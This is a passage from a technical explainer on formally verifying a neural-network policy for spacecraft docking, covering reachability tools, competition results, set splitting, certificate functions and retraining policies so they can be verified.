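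CLIPPER works in discrete time and approximates the motion with forward Euler, which in the docking problem moves the deputy at its starting velocity for the whole second. At full thrust, this puts the deputy about 4 centimetres from its true position along each axis. The discrete-time analysis also doesn't cover the moments between decisions. A proof from CLIPPER would therefore concern a slightly different system from the benchmark's. That difference looks fairly easy to remove for docking, since the exact motion under constant thrust is also linear.

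It is harder to say which tool is best overall. Kochdumper and colleagues compared published computation times and found their polynomial zonotopes faster than the other methods on most benchmarks. They attributed the slowness of POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, to error intervals that grow quickly. Wang and colleagues ran the tools on one machine and found POLAR-Express the fastest and most precise overall. Each team was testing its own method. The second comparison is fairer on speed because it used the same machine for every tool, but Wang and colleagues also had to choose the settings for their competitors' tools.

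A more serious problem appeared in their tests on a quadrotor benchmark, where the sets that CORA computed did not contain all the simulated flights and so were not over-approximations. The induction proves that the method is sound, but a "verified" verdict also depends on the code being correct. Comparing the computed sets with many simulated flights takes little effort and can catch such mistakes. Xie and Alanwar did this for all their certified results and found no violations.

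### Splitting the initial set

If the sets become too loose, the verifier can divide the initial set into smaller boxes and run the calculation on each one. The claim holds for the full initial set if it holds for every box. Smaller boxes narrow the ranges that reach the tanh units and reduce the error introduced when the verifier loses track of how variables depend on each other.

In the one-axis example, if the verifier divides the velocity range into equal pieces, interval arithmetic correctly moves the centre of each piece towards zero by 10% a second, but still widens the piece by 10% a second. With 46 pieces, the computed velocities stay within ±0.28 m/s for all 40 seconds. But dividing each of the four docking variables into 46 pieces would make about 4.5 million boxes. Keeping the symbol α gave the exact answer without splitting.

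Tools therefore try to split only where it helps, which for docking is mainly the fast starts near the closest corner. *Branch and bound* does this automatically. It checks a box, sets it aside if the claim holds there, and otherwise splits it and checks the pieces. It stops when every box has passed or when it finds a counterexample. The boxes are independent, so a computer can check many at once.

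The number of boxes depends on the policy as well as the tool. In the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes to verify an ordinary policy for steering a robot around an obstacle, but only 25 for one trained to be robust to small changes in its input. Using fewer boxes does not always make a proof faster. On a double pendulum, JuliaReach used 72 boxes and took 14 minutes, while CROWN-Reach used 225 and took 67 seconds.

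Most tools split only the initial set of states, but CLIPPER can also split the set at a later time. This is useful if the set starts small and becomes loose midway through the flight, because the verifier can divide it at that point. From then on, each piece needs its own calculation, since bounds computed for one piece don't apply to the others. CLIPPER chooses splits by estimating how strongly each candidate affects the bound being improved.

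Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting sets at any time with splitting them only at the start, allowing the program 96 pieces on each of two benchmarks. Splitting at any time reduced the volume of the final sets by factors of 1.4 and 1.7, but the calculations took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. The gain is useful but modest compared with that from keeping the link between velocity and thrust.

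### Why a safe policy can get the verdict "unknown"

The braking controller in the one-axis example slows the deputy every second, but an interval-based verifier would return "unknown" because it could neither prove the speed rule nor find a trajectory that violates it.

With the docking policy, the excess can come from wide bounds on the tanh units, links between variables lost when the tool merges generators or converts between set descriptions, or a crude check of the speed rule. These errors can also compound, because a wider set of states loosens the tanh bounds, which widens the range of thrusts and then the next set of states. The computed set can therefore grow slowly for many seconds and then expand rapidly, even when every simulated flight stays well behaved.

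If the policy keeps some margin below the limit on every flight, splitting the boxes should eventually produce a proof, because the errors over a fixed 40 seconds shrink towards zero as the boxes shrink. But the proof may need more boxes than any computer can check, and an engineer can't tell in advance whether the policy has that margin.

An unknown verdict can still help an engineer decide what to do next. A tool that splits the initial set into boxes can report which ones passed. Those boxes are proved safe regardless of the results for the rest. For the others, the engineer can simulate more flights to look for a real violation or use more computation to attempt a proof.

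## What verification tools have achieved on the docking benchmark

No tool in the competition has proved the docking claim for the full initial set, and none has found a flight that violates it. The best result is JuliaReach's proof for a quarter of the set. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues described the benchmark as "unsolved one more year".

### The record from 2023 to 2026

| Year | Tool | Verdict | Time (s) | Part of the initial set proved |
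| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | CORA | unknown | 73.9 | none |
| 2023 | JuliaReach | unknown on the full set, verified on a smaller one | 0.5 | 1/254,000 |
| 2023 | NNV | unknown | not listed | none |
| 2024 | CORA | unknown | 79.6 | none |
| 2024 | JuliaReach | unknown on the full set, verified on a smaller one | 4.0 | 1/4 |
| 2024 | GoTube | no result on the full set, statistical result on a smaller one | 54.2 | none (1/16 with 90% confidence) |
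| 2024 | NNV | unknown | 0.0 | none |
| 2025 | CORA | unknown | 100.1 | none |
| 2025 | JuliaReach | unknown on the full set, verified on a smaller one | 4.5 | 1/4 |
| 2025 | NNV | unknown | not listed | none |
| 2026 | CORA | unknown | 95.0 | none |
| 2026 | JuliaReach | unknown on the full set, verified on a smaller one | 7.5 | 1/4 |

In 2023, JuliaReach could prove the rule only for a deputy starting between 87 and 89 metres along each axis, with each velocity component within 0.01 m/s of zero, according to that year's competition report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. A year later, it proved the rule for the whole starting square with each velocity component within 0.14 m/s of zero, a set with more than 60,000 times the four-dimensional volume.

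JuliaReach's numerical settings became much looser in the same year. The error tolerance rose from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.5, and the order of the Taylor expansions in time fell from 5 to 3. Finer settings normally give tighter sets, so the method could probably have proved more in 2023 than the tiny set it did. It may also be able to prove more than the quarter it proves now, since none of the competition reports gives a result for a velocity range between 0.14 and 0.28 m/s.

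The results table in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists JuliaReach's docking result as verified and labels it as applying to a small initial set. The 2025 and 2026 tables list the result as unknown, although the accompanying text describes the same partial proof with the same settings. The times in those tables match the times given in the text for the partial proof, so they almost certainly measure that run. The listing changed because the later entries describe the full initial set, not because JuliaReach lost an ability.

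CORA has returned "unknown" every year. Its simulated flights look stable, but its developers report each time that the reachable set "explodes over time". In 2023, simulating flights took about 12 seconds, and computing and checking sets took 61 seconds. For 2026, the developers tuned CORA's settings for every benchmark, so default settings alone do not explain that year's verdict.

GoTube took part only in 2024 and offers a weaker guarantee. It searches for the flights that stray furthest and builds an enclosure that contains all flights with a chosen confidence, which was 90% in the competition. Its developers could check the speed rule only on a set with half the radius of the full docking set. If this means halving every range around its centre, GoTube's set lies inside the one on which JuliaReach proved the rule with certainty. GoTube's results also include a tick for the full set,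 but it covers only computing the flights, not checking the speed rule.

NNV's developers attempted docking in 2023 and blamed their method's imprecision for the failure. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the developers gave the same explanation for all of NNV's unknown verdicts in 2025. The zero in the 2024 table appears to be a placeholder, not the result of a completed run, and NNV did not take part in 2026. CROWN-Reach joined the competition in 2024 and immrax in 2025, but neither has a listed docking result.

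Loading the policy correctly has also been a problem. The benchmark supplies the network in ONNX, a common exchange format, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues cite docking as a case where some software did not support the input and output scaling stored in the file. If a verifier applies the scaling incorrectly, it analyses a different policy. Engineers should therefore compare the loaded network's commands with the original's on a few thousand states before trusting any result.

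### The comparison in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues report docking results for the two tools that have none in the competition. In September 2026, they compared six tools on discrete-time versions of the competition's problems. Their own tool, CLIPPER, was inconclusive on docking, as were CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax. Two older tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, could not be applied to it because they translate the network into linear constraints with some integer variables, which works for ReLU units but not for the docking policy's tanh units.

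Four more failures add little evidence that the claim is too hard to prove. The comparison uses the same symbol for a tool that was too imprecise and one that stopped with an error. Akinwande and colleagues also had to modify CROWN-Reach and immrax to work in discrete time, and CROWN-Reach did much worse than in the competition. It was inconclusive on a cruise-control problem whose continuous-time version it verifies in about 3 seconds. All four tools were inconclusive on the quadrotor problem, although CORA verifies the competition's version in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach does so in 58 minutes.

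The comparison's search for counterexamples is more informative. Akinwande and colleagues sampled flights on every problem and marked four claims as false. The docking claim was not among them, so another search has failed to find a violation, at least in the discrete-time model. They count docking among the eight problems whose claims hold, but their only evidence for docking is this sampling.

In an earlier test in 2023, Wang and colleagues ran POLAR-Express on their own version of the docking problem, which has 120 control steps instead of 40. It also starts from a different initial set, so a verdict on it neither proves nor refutes the competition's claim.

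### Why the verdict is still "unknown"

The competition's organisers, Sasaki and colleagues, attribute the docking problem's difficulty to its nonlinear speed rule, which is unlike any other rule in the competition. They note that the problem's dynamics and controller are among the simpler ones.

JuliaReach's partial proof is evidence against this explanation. The proof covered a smaller range of velocities than the full claim, but used the same rule, policy, equations of motion, starting positions and 40-second horizon. If the form of the rule were enough to make JuliaReach fail, it should have failed on the smaller range too.

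The rule can't be why CORA's set explodes either, because a verifier applies the rule only after computing the set. A simpler rule would leave the set just as large.

By a rough calculation, if a verifier used only the fact that each thrust lies between −1 and 1 newton, and not which thrust the policy commands in each state, its bounds would grow after 40 seconds to about 3.6 m/s on each velocity component and to a range of roughly −10 to 185 metres on x. A deputy that obeys the rule moves at most about 20 metres in that time. CORA's published plot of x has an axis from −50 to 200 metres. The axis range does not give the exact size of the set, but it is consistent with a computation that has lost most of the information about the thrust by the end.

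The rule may still make a proof somewhat harder. The simplest check compares the highest speed in the set with the limit at the shortest distance. This loses no margin at the start, because one of the starting states has both the highest speed and the shortest distance. Later, the policy may let distant deputies fly faster than near ones, which the rule allows, and the check would then apply the nearest deputy's limit to the fastest one. The limit varies by about 0.10 m/s across the starting square, so the check could lose roughly that much margin. JuliaReach's partial proof covered the whole square, so any such loss did not prevent that proof.

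The thin starting margin more convincingly explains JuliaReach's failure on the full set. With the halved velocity range, one second of full thrust cannot use up even the smallest starting margin, so the verifier could prove that second safe without any information about the policy's first command. With the full range, a small overestimate of that command can use up the whole margin.

GoTube's result also suggests that the margin matters. GoTube does not accumulate errors from one time step to the next, so its sets should not explode as CORA's do, but it still could not prove the rule for the full initial set. It could enclose the flights from that set at every time step only with a looser fit, and even a slightly loose enclosure can cross a limit when the starting margin is so thin.

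But halving the velocities also made the set smaller, which tightens the bounds on the policy, so the partial proof doesn't establish whether JuliaReach needed the larger margin or the smaller set. An engineer could help separate the two by splitting the full velocity range at zero on both axes and running JuliaReach on each of the four resulting sets. Velocities in each set would span 0.28 m/s per axis, as wide as the range JuliaReach already handles, but each set would still contain a start with a margin of only 0.007 m/s.

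The experiment would take half a minute at 7.5 seconds per run. If JuliaReach verified all four sets, that would prove the full claim. If it failed on them, the size of the set could not be the whole explanation. The margin would then be the most likely cause, although the policy might also be harder to bound at high speeds.

The time of the check's first failure is another clue to its cause. A failure in the first second or two suggests the thin margin, while one after 30 seconds suggests growth. The competition reports do not give this time for docking, but a tool that checks the rule at every step could easily record it.

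On the present evidence, growth is enough to explain CORA's result. JuliaReach probably failed because the margin was too small for its ordinary imprecision, and the nonlinear rule is at most a contributing cause.

### Searching for a counterexample first

An engineer who has to keep the policy as it is should first search for violations of the safety claim. This search usually takes far less effort than a proof, and one confirmed violation would rule out a full proof.

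Random flights rarely test the starts with the smallest margins. Only about one in 100,000 starts in the benchmark's initial set has a margin below 0.02 m/s, so a thousand random flights have about a 1% chance of including at least one. These starts are all near the corner closest to the chief and have close to the maximum speed on both axes.

JuliaReach's developers instead look for counterexamples at the extremes of the starting set. In the airplane benchmark, they start every uncertain variable at its highest value. The claim then fails within seven control periods, which the tool confirms in about 2 seconds. The docking benchmark's starting set has 16 corners, so simulating a flight from each takes almost no time. The corner nearest the chief with both velocities at −0.28 m/s is the one to try first, because from there the deputy flies straight towards the chief and the speed limit falls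 as it approaches.

A violation may also happen later, for instance if the policy speeds the spacecraft up in mid-flight until it is close to the limit. To look for this, an engineer can record the smallest margin in each flight and then search around the starts that gave the lowest values. A proof is more likely to succeed if the smallest margin found is large, but even a very precise verifier may fail if that margin is 0.001 m/s.

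### Proving less, or proving it with a different rule

If the search finds nothing, the engineer can shrink the initial set until a verifier succeeds, as competitors often do. JuliaReach proves the quadrotor claim only when each of the six uncertain variables is limited to 1% of its original range, and CORA verifies a cart balancing a pole only when every range is cut to 40%.

For docking, the obvious step is to find the largest velocity range that JuliaReach can prove safe. A binary search between 0.14 and 0.28 m/s would locate the boundary to within about 0.005 m/s in five runs, which would take less than a minute in total. A proof for velocities up to 0.25 m/s would cover 80% of the initial set, with a smallest starting margin of 0.05 m/s, about seven times the benchmark's.

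A smaller starting set can be enough if the mission can guarantee that the deputy starts inside it. A conventional controller could fly an earlier phase of the approach and slow the deputy to at most 0.14 m/s along each axis before handing over to the learned policy. JuliaReach's existing proof would then cover the next 40 seconds for any handover in the starting square, even if the policy sped the deputy up again. This would make the handover condition stricter and might slow the approach.

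The rule itself can also be made easier to check. As Mandal and colleagues did for their own policy, the engineer can replace it with stricter linear constraints. For the benchmark's starting square, two conditions are enough:

|ẋ| ≤ 0.1414 + n(x + y)

|ẏ| ≤ 0.1414 + n(x + y)

If both conditions hold, the deputy's speed is at most √2 times the right-hand side, which is no more than 0.2 + 2n(x + y)/√2. Since (x + y)/√2 never exceeds the distance √(x² + y²), the deputy also obeys the original rule. Without the absolute values, these conditions become four linear inequalities.

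Every starting state in the benchmark satisfies these constraints. The right-hand side is smallest at the nearest corner, at about 0.285 m/s, and no starting velocity component exceeds 0.28 m/s. The nonlinear form of the rule can therefore be avoided, and a tool that accepts only linear constraints could attempt the benchmark in this form.

The conditions are much stricter for a deputy flying along one axis. At the nearest corner they limit it to 0.285 m/s, although the original rule allows 0.403 m/s. If the policy flies at a speed between those two limits along one axis, the proof will fail even though the deputy obeys the original rule. An engineer can reduce this gap by using eight inequalities, which allow an octagon of velocities instead of a square. The octagon keeps the permitted speed less than 10% below the true limit everywhere in the starting square.

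A flight that breaks only the linear conditions is not a counterexample to the original claim. Linear conditions also don't slow the growth of a reachable set, so they probably wouldn't change CORA's result. They are more likely to help a tool that keeps its sets small but checks the nonlinear rule crudely.

### Getting more precision from the tools

A tool that returns "unknown" can sometimes prove the same claim with more computation. In 2023, CORA could not verify the quadrotor when it enclosed every neuron between straight lines, but it succeeded after refining the enclosures of selected neurons. In 2024, it returned "unknown" after 8 seconds for the ordinary policy in a robot navigation benchmark. A year later, it proved the same claim about the same policy in 423 seconds by repeatedly splitting the set of possible states.

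Other tools may also succeed where one has failed. CORA has returned "unknown" for one of the double-pendulum controllers in each of the last three competitions, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both verify it after splitting the initial set. For docking, the competition has tested only a few combinations of tool, settings and splitting, so the repeated "unknown" verdicts don't show that every available method would fail.

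Splitting is the most direct option because it needs no new theory, but the number of boxes rises quickly in four dimensions. Cutting each axis into ten pieces produces 10,000 boxes, each measuring 3.6 metres along both position axes and 0.056 m/s along both velocity axes. Running them one after another at 7.5 seconds each would take about 21 hours.

That wait is acceptable for a spacecraft, and it could be much shorter. The competition's 64-core server could in principle finish all the boxes in about 20 minutes if each core handled one at a time. Small boxes may also run faster than large ones. JuliaReach took half a second on its tiny set in 2023, though with different settings. CORA takes 95 seconds per box, so the same 10,000 runs would take 11 days in sequence.

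But 10,000 boxes may not be enough. Using smaller boxes reduces the verifier's error, but the box containing the start closest to the limit is still just as close to it. If many boxes fail, halving the boxes along every axis multiplies their number by 16 and raises the sequential time from 21 hours to about two weeks.

Uniform splitting is also wasteful. JuliaReach already handles the full range of positions when the velocities are small, so the engineer could start by splitting only the velocity axes. Splitting each of these axes into ten pieces would give 100 boxes, which would take about 12 minutes to verify. Sixteen of these boxes lie entirely within the velocity range JuliaReach has already verified, so the engineer can skip them.

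For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach proved the claim by dividing the initial set into 1,024 boxes and checking them in parallel for 58 minutes. JuliaReach did not split the set and could prove the claim for only a tiny part of it. No competition report describes a comparable attempt on docking.

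## Proving safe arrival with certificate functions

Following sets of states gets harder as the flight gets longer. A *certificate function* avoids this by reducing a claim about whole flights to a check on single steps. It assigns a number to every state of the deputy. If every unsafe state has a higher number than any starting state, and every step lowers the number until the deputy arrives, then no flight can reach an unsafe state or continue forever without arriving.

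Control engineers have long used a *Lyapunov function* to prove that a system reaches its goal and a *barrier function* to prove that it stays safe. They can also use barrier functions in a runtime filter. Mandal and colleagues combined the two kinds of function into one, V, and used it to prove that small neural policies dock safely.

### Three conditions and a short proof

Let x be the deputy's state and x′ its state one step later under the policy. V is a certificate if there are numbers α > β and ε > 0 for which three conditions hold:

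1. V(x) ≤ β for every x in the initial set.
2. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe x.
3. V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every x outside the goal that has V(x) ≤ β.

V also needs a lowest value, ψ. Any V that a computer calculates with finite-precision numbers has one.

These conditions are enough to prove safe arrival. Every flight from the initial set starts with V at or below β. Until the deputy arrives, each step lowers V by at least ε, so V stays below β and the third condition applies again at the next step. Unsafe states have V of at least α, which is larger than β, so the deputy never enters one. After t steps without arriving, V is at most β − tε. Since V cannot fall below ψ, the deputy must arrive within (β − ψ)/ε steps.

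The proof covers the flight only until the deputy reaches the goal. The third condition no longer applies inside the goal, so the deputy could drift out again. This doesn't matter if docking ends the flight.

### A small example

Suppose a deputy moves along one axis and its policy shortens the distance d to the chief by 20% every second. The deputy starts at most 3 metres away, its goal is to come within 0.35 metres, and any distance of 4 metres or more is unsafe.

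One candidate is V = d, with β = 3 and α = 4. The first two conditions hold immediately. In each step V falls by 0.2d, which is more than 0.07 everywhere outside the goal, so the third condition holds with ε = 0.07. V cannot go below 0, so the deputy arrives within 3/0.07 steps, or 42 at most. From 3 metres, the distances are 2.4, 1.92, 1.54 and so on, and the deputy arrives on step 10. The bound is loose because it is calculated from the smallest fall in V, which happens only near the goal.

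Distance alone won't work as the certificate because a real spacecraft can't stop at once. Suppose the deputy is 1 metre from the chief and drifting away at 0.1 m/s. Even with full thrust towards the chief, it is 1.058 metres away a second later, so V = d rises under any policy. Adding twice the outward velocity to V fixes this case. V then starts at 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 and falls to about 1.09 a second later, because the thrust has cut the outward velocity to 0.017 m/s.

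For docking in two dimensions, V has to balance four variables and suit the flights the policy produces. Mandal and colleagues trained a second neural network to compute V rather than designing it by hand.

### Fitting the docking problem to the verifier

Their trained policies took at least 50 steps on average to dock, and a verifier checking a whole flight directly would need a copy of the policy for every step. The third condition covers only one step, so to check it the verifier needs one copy of the policy and two copies of V.

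Even this check takes a lot of computation. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Mandal and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest networks that would still train in a reasonable time. They chose a policy with two hidden layers of 20 units and a certificate with two hidden layers of 30. The policy has about 560 weights and the certificate about 1,100, while the competition's docking policy has about 67,000.

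The verifier, Marabou, handles piecewise-linear functions, so both networks use ReLU units instead of tanh, and the goal is a square 0.7 metres wide centred on the chief. The square fits just inside the original docking circle, which has a radius of 0.5 metres.

Each of the two square roots in the speed rule is the length of an arrow, and an arrow's length equals its largest projection onto any direction. Taking only N evenly spaced directions θ gives a lower and an upper bound on the length of an arrow (a, b):

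under(a, b) = the largest value of a·cos θ + b·sin θ

over(a, b) = under(a, b) / cos(π/N)

A state then counts as unsafe if

over(ẋ, ẏ) > 0.2 + 2n · under(x, y)

This version overestimates the speed and underestimates the distance, so any state that passes also obeys the original rule. In a companion study, Mandal and colleagues used 400 directions, which makes the rule stricter by less than 0.00001 m/s at distances of up to 16 metres. By symmetry, the verifier needs only the 101 directions in one quadrant.

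The full claim is that a deputy starting at rest anywhere in a square centred on the chief will reach the 0.7-metre square without breaking the speed rule or going more than 1 metre beyond the edge of the starting square. The speed rule also applies on arrival, where it limits the deputy's speed to about 0.201 m/s. The claim covers only the policy's decision times, not the moments between them.

### Training with counterexamples

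Training starts with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning. The program then adjusts the policy and the certificate together, penalising every sampled state that violates a condition. For the third condition, the penalty at a state x is

max(0, δ + ε + V(x′) − V(x))

where δ is a small extra margin. The penalty is zero only if V falls by at least δ + ε.

When the total penalty on the samples reaches zero, Marabou searches the continuous range of states for a violation. If it finds one, the program adds nearby states to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when Marabou finds no violation, or after 12 hours. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) traces this method to the automatic writing of software and describes it as surprisingly effective for one that pairs an imprecise learner with an exact verifier.

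A counterexample in this loop is weaker evidence than a counterexample flight. It identifies a state where V fails to fall, but the flight from that state may still be safe and arrive. A timeout is inconclusive, like an "unknown" verdict, because the policy may be bad, the certificate network may be too small, or training may have got stuck.

### Filtered certificates

With plain certificates, the loop succeeded in one of five attempts with a starting square only 2 metres wide, and it never succeeded with a larger square.

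Mandal and colleagues improved this with a *filtered certificate*, which first runs simple tests to check whether a state is in the goal or unsafe. It returns −10 for any goal state and 1.2 for any unsafe state, and calls the network only for the remaining states. With α just above 1, the second condition then holds automatically, so training and verification can leave it out.

Fixing the goal's value also makes the third condition easier to learn. An untrained network may give some goal states a high value, so that the value rises when a deputy arrives there. With the goal's value fixed at −10, the value drops by a large amount on every arrival.

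### Chains of certificates

Filtered certificates worked for squares up to 6 metres wide but failed for larger ones. To cover larger squares, Mandal and colleagues trained a series of policies, each with its own certificate. The innermost policy takes the deputy from a small square to the chief. The next policy starts from a larger square and only has to bring the deputy to a state where the inner certificate is at or below β. From there, the inner proof covers the rest of the flight.

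| Width of starting square | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Last link of a chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not needed |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not needed |
| 6 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 22 m | not tried | not tried | 5 of 5 |

The largest proof covers a square 22 metres wide in five links, with squares 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 metres wide. Total run time averaged 7.7 hours and ranged from 5.7 to 9.1 hours. These totals include only the fastest successful attempt at each earlier link. An engineer could match these times by running five attempts in parallel and continuing from whichever finished first. A single machine would probably take longer, especially since three of the five attempts at the 6-metre link timed out after 12 hours.

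In the fastest run, the last link took 2.1 hours, about twice as long as any earlier one. The competition's starting square reaches 106 metres along each axis, so extending the chain to it in steps of the same size would take another 48 links. That might take only days of computing, but the last link's longer run time is a reason for doubt, as is the fact that the competition's deputy starts with some velocity.

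With a chain, the spacecraft carries five policies and a rule for switching between them. The rule has to evaluate the next certificate to determine when to switch, so the certificate becomes part of the flight software. These networks are tiny, so the extra computation is small.

The proof also guarantees little about how long docking takes, only that the deputy arrives eventually. Mandal and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to 10⁻⁷, so the bound allows ten million steps for every unit that V can fall, or about 116 days at one step per second. The real flights are surely much shorter, because training aimed for a fall of at least 10⁻⁴ and earlier policies docked in 50 to 60 steps.

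### Why spiralling flights defeated induction

Mandal and colleagues also tried to prove arrival without training a certificate. They could not do this by showing that the deputy gets closer to the chief at every step, because their policies often flew the deputy in spirals, along which the distance repeatedly rises and falls.

*k-induction* allows the deputy to retreat temporarily, as long as it turns back within k steps. The verifier starts from an arbitrary state, not just one in the initial set, and checks that some measure of progress has improved k steps later. But a wide spiral requires a large k, and each extra step adds another copy of the policy to the verification problem. The counterexamples tended to cluster where the deputy was already close to the chief along one axis and needed an elaborate manoeuvre to close the gap along the other.

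In the companion study, Mandal and colleagues first tried this on a policy with two layers of 256 units from the original docking environment. Verification was slow, and in many regions they found counterexamples for every k they tried. One of these was the flight that began about 0.7 metres from the chief and headed steadily away. They also tried describing positions by distance and angle, which simplified the progress measure but made the equations of motion too nonlinear to verify.

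They then trained a policy with 20 units per layer that flew more directly, and weakened the property. After k steps, at least one of two quantities had to be smaller:

|x| + |y|  or  |ẋ| + |ẏ|

The first is a substitute for distance and the second for speed. Marabou proved the property for all positions within 25 metres of the chief and velocities up to 0.2 m/s, both measured along each axis. The proof was split into 71 regions, with k between 1 and 12. The median region took under 2 seconds and the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the chief were the hardest to verify.

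The weaker property proves that the deputy must get closer to the chief at some point, but not that it arrives. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling until it was below zero, which is impossible. A deputy that swung back and forth past the chief forever could still satisfy the property, because its distance would fall on every swing inwards and its speed would fall on every swing outwards. Ruling this out requires proving that a deputy keeps getting closer once it has begun to approach, which Mandal and colleagues left for future work. The argument also assumes that the deputy stays within the ranges they checked, and the result does not cover the speed rule.

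### Searching for a controller and its proof together

Much simpler controllers allow much stronger proofs. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) searched for docking controllers that come with certificates. Each thrust is a weighted sum of the deputy's position and velocity, not the output of a neural network, so eight numbers define the whole controller. The certificate is a quadratic function of the state, defined by ten more numbers.

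An evolutionary search repeatedly changes both sets of numbers and keeps the best candidates. Some changes are random, and others come from a language model. The language model is not used to judge whether a candidate is acceptable, and it is not used in flight.

These certificates fall by a fixed fraction at each step, where Mandal and colleagues' fall by a fixed amount. Let z be the deputy's state, with ‖z‖ its size when positions in metres and velocities in m/s are combined into one length. If V shrinks to at most ρ times its value at every step, starts no higher than c, and is never less than a‖z‖², then the deputy has docked once

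ρᴺ · c ≤ a · 0.02²

The docking tolerance of 0.02 limits each position error to 2 centimetres and each velocity error to 2 centimetres per second. The smallest N that satisfies the inequality is the proved docking time. In a typical good design, ρ is 0.772, and V shrinks by a factor of about 19,000 in 38 one-second steps. The same certificate proves that the deputy obeys its speed limit at every later step and stays docked.

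With the two best language models, the median proved docking time was 38 or 38.5 steps. A standard classical design method reached 52 steps, and a classical method that also tuned the certificate for docking time reached 40. Jain and colleagues detected no difference between the tuned method and the two best models, so the benefit seems to come mostly from choosing the certificate well, not from using a language model.

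The checker uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Each condition requires a quadratic expression to be positive for every nonzero state. The checker rewrites the expression as a weighted sum of squares and accepts it only if every weight is positive, which takes milliseconds. It checks whether V shrinks, whether the speed limit holds, and whether the certificate covers the required starting states. It also checks the docking time. The proof assistant Lean then checks a complete formal proof for the best design from each method.

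Rounding affected even simple calculations. In one case with ρ = 0.99996, ordinary computer arithmetic gave a docking time of 10,000 steps instead of the correct 10,001. Rounding may be a bigger concern for Mandal and colleagues' proofs, because their required fall of 10⁻⁷ is about the size of the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1.

However, the docking problem is much easier than the competition's. The three required starting points are only 1.1 to 1.3 metres from the chief. At 1.2 metres the speed limit is 0.8 m/s, about four times what the competition's rule allows there. The search also places no limit on thrust. With limited thrusters the controller is no longer linear, so a certificate for the linear version may not apply.

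Jain and colleagues tested this afterwards by limiting acceleration to 0.2 m/s² along each axis, more than twice the maximum for the competition's deputy. Of 12 docking designs, 11 still had a proof of arrival, with docking times up to 2.2 times as long. For a controller designed by hand, the proved time was 641 steps. These later proofs do not cover the speed limit, so no design in the study is proved both to obey the speed limit and to arrive with limited thrust.

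### How certificates compare with reachable sets

| | Reachable sets, best competition result | Chain of neural certificates | *Proof-Carrying Evolution* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | one neural policy, about 67,000 weights | five neural policies, about 560 weights each | linear, eight numbers |
| Starts covered | 36 m square at 99 to 150 m from the chief, up to 0.14 m/s along each axis | 22 m square around the chief, at rest | a region containing three starts about 1.2 m away |
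| Time covered | 40 seconds | until arrival | unlimited |
| Arrival proved | no | yes, without a useful time limit | yes, in about 38 steps for the best designs |
| Controller fixed before the proof | yes | no | no |

Certificates are clearly better for proving safety over a long flight and for proving arrival, because a longer flight doesn't by itself make either proof harder. The comparison on region size is less clear, because the competition result covers a larger square and a range of velocities but follows the deputy for only a small part of its approach.

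Mandal and colleagues also tried and failed to prove arrival with reachable sets. They divided the states into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could move into the second. If no path of arrows loops or leaves the region, the deputy must arrive. But the arrows kept forming loops, even with smaller cells, and every cell had a path leading out of the region. Because they drew an arrow even if only one state in a cell could make the move, a path of arrows can join movements that no single flight could make.

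Kresse and colleagues later used cells to prove safety, changing the policy as well as the analysis. Their policies give one fixed command throughout each cell, so the verifier does not have to bound a network's output. On three tasks, including two-dimensional docking, they repaired policies that had failed verification until the policies passed. Their method can also guarantee safety with no time limit if the computation finds an invariant, which happens when every state reachable after one more step already lies inside the current set.

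The main advantage of reachable sets is that they can be used on an existing policy, but in principle certificates can too. If a policy brings the deputy safely to the goal from every start within some fixed number of steps, a certificate for it must exist. V can be the number of steps left, with a higher value for every state from which the deputy doesn't arrive safely in time. It is difficult to find a certificate that a small network can represent. On a spiralling flight, the deputy may just reach the docking square from one start but just miss it from a neighbouring one and have to go round again, so the number of steps left jumps sharply between the two starts.

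The evidence so far suggests that it is hard to find a certificate for a controller after designing it, even if the controller is linear. Jain and colleagues ran a search that chose controllers by simulated performance alone. They looked for new certificates for 9,399 of the resulting controllers that had passed a basic stability check, and found only 2. When the same search reserved some places for candidates with valid certificates, it produced 515 new certified designs out of 10,120. The controllers without certificates may still be safe, since the method tried only quadratic certificates. But an engineer who wants this kind of proof should probably plan for it during training.

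## Retraining or repairing a policy so that it can be verified

Whether a proof succeeds depends on the policy as well as the verifier. A verifier has to bound the policy's commands over whole sets of states, and some safe policies are much easier to bound than others. An engineer can train the policy to make it easier to verify, as Mandal and colleagues did when they trained policies together with certificates, or can correct the policy where the proof fails.

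### Two policies for the same task

The competition includes a navigation task for comparing training methods. A simulated robot starts in a small square and has 6 seconds to reach a goal region without touching an obstacle. Its policy chooses a new command every 0.2 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues describe two policies for this task, both with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other trained on sets of states instead of single states. The 2026 verification times were:

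| Tool | Standard policy | Policy trained on sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | 33 s |

CORA and CROWN-Reach both prove that the standard policy is safe in this task, though CORA succeeds only with repeated splitting. JuliaReach still fails to verify the policy.

CORA's 180-fold speed-up may overstate the training method's benefit, because some of CORA's developers also created the method, and both use the same kind of zonotope calculation. But CROWN-Reach, which bounds networks differently, also became six times faster. The comparison covers only one pair of policies, so the gain could be very different on another task.

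### Training on sets of states

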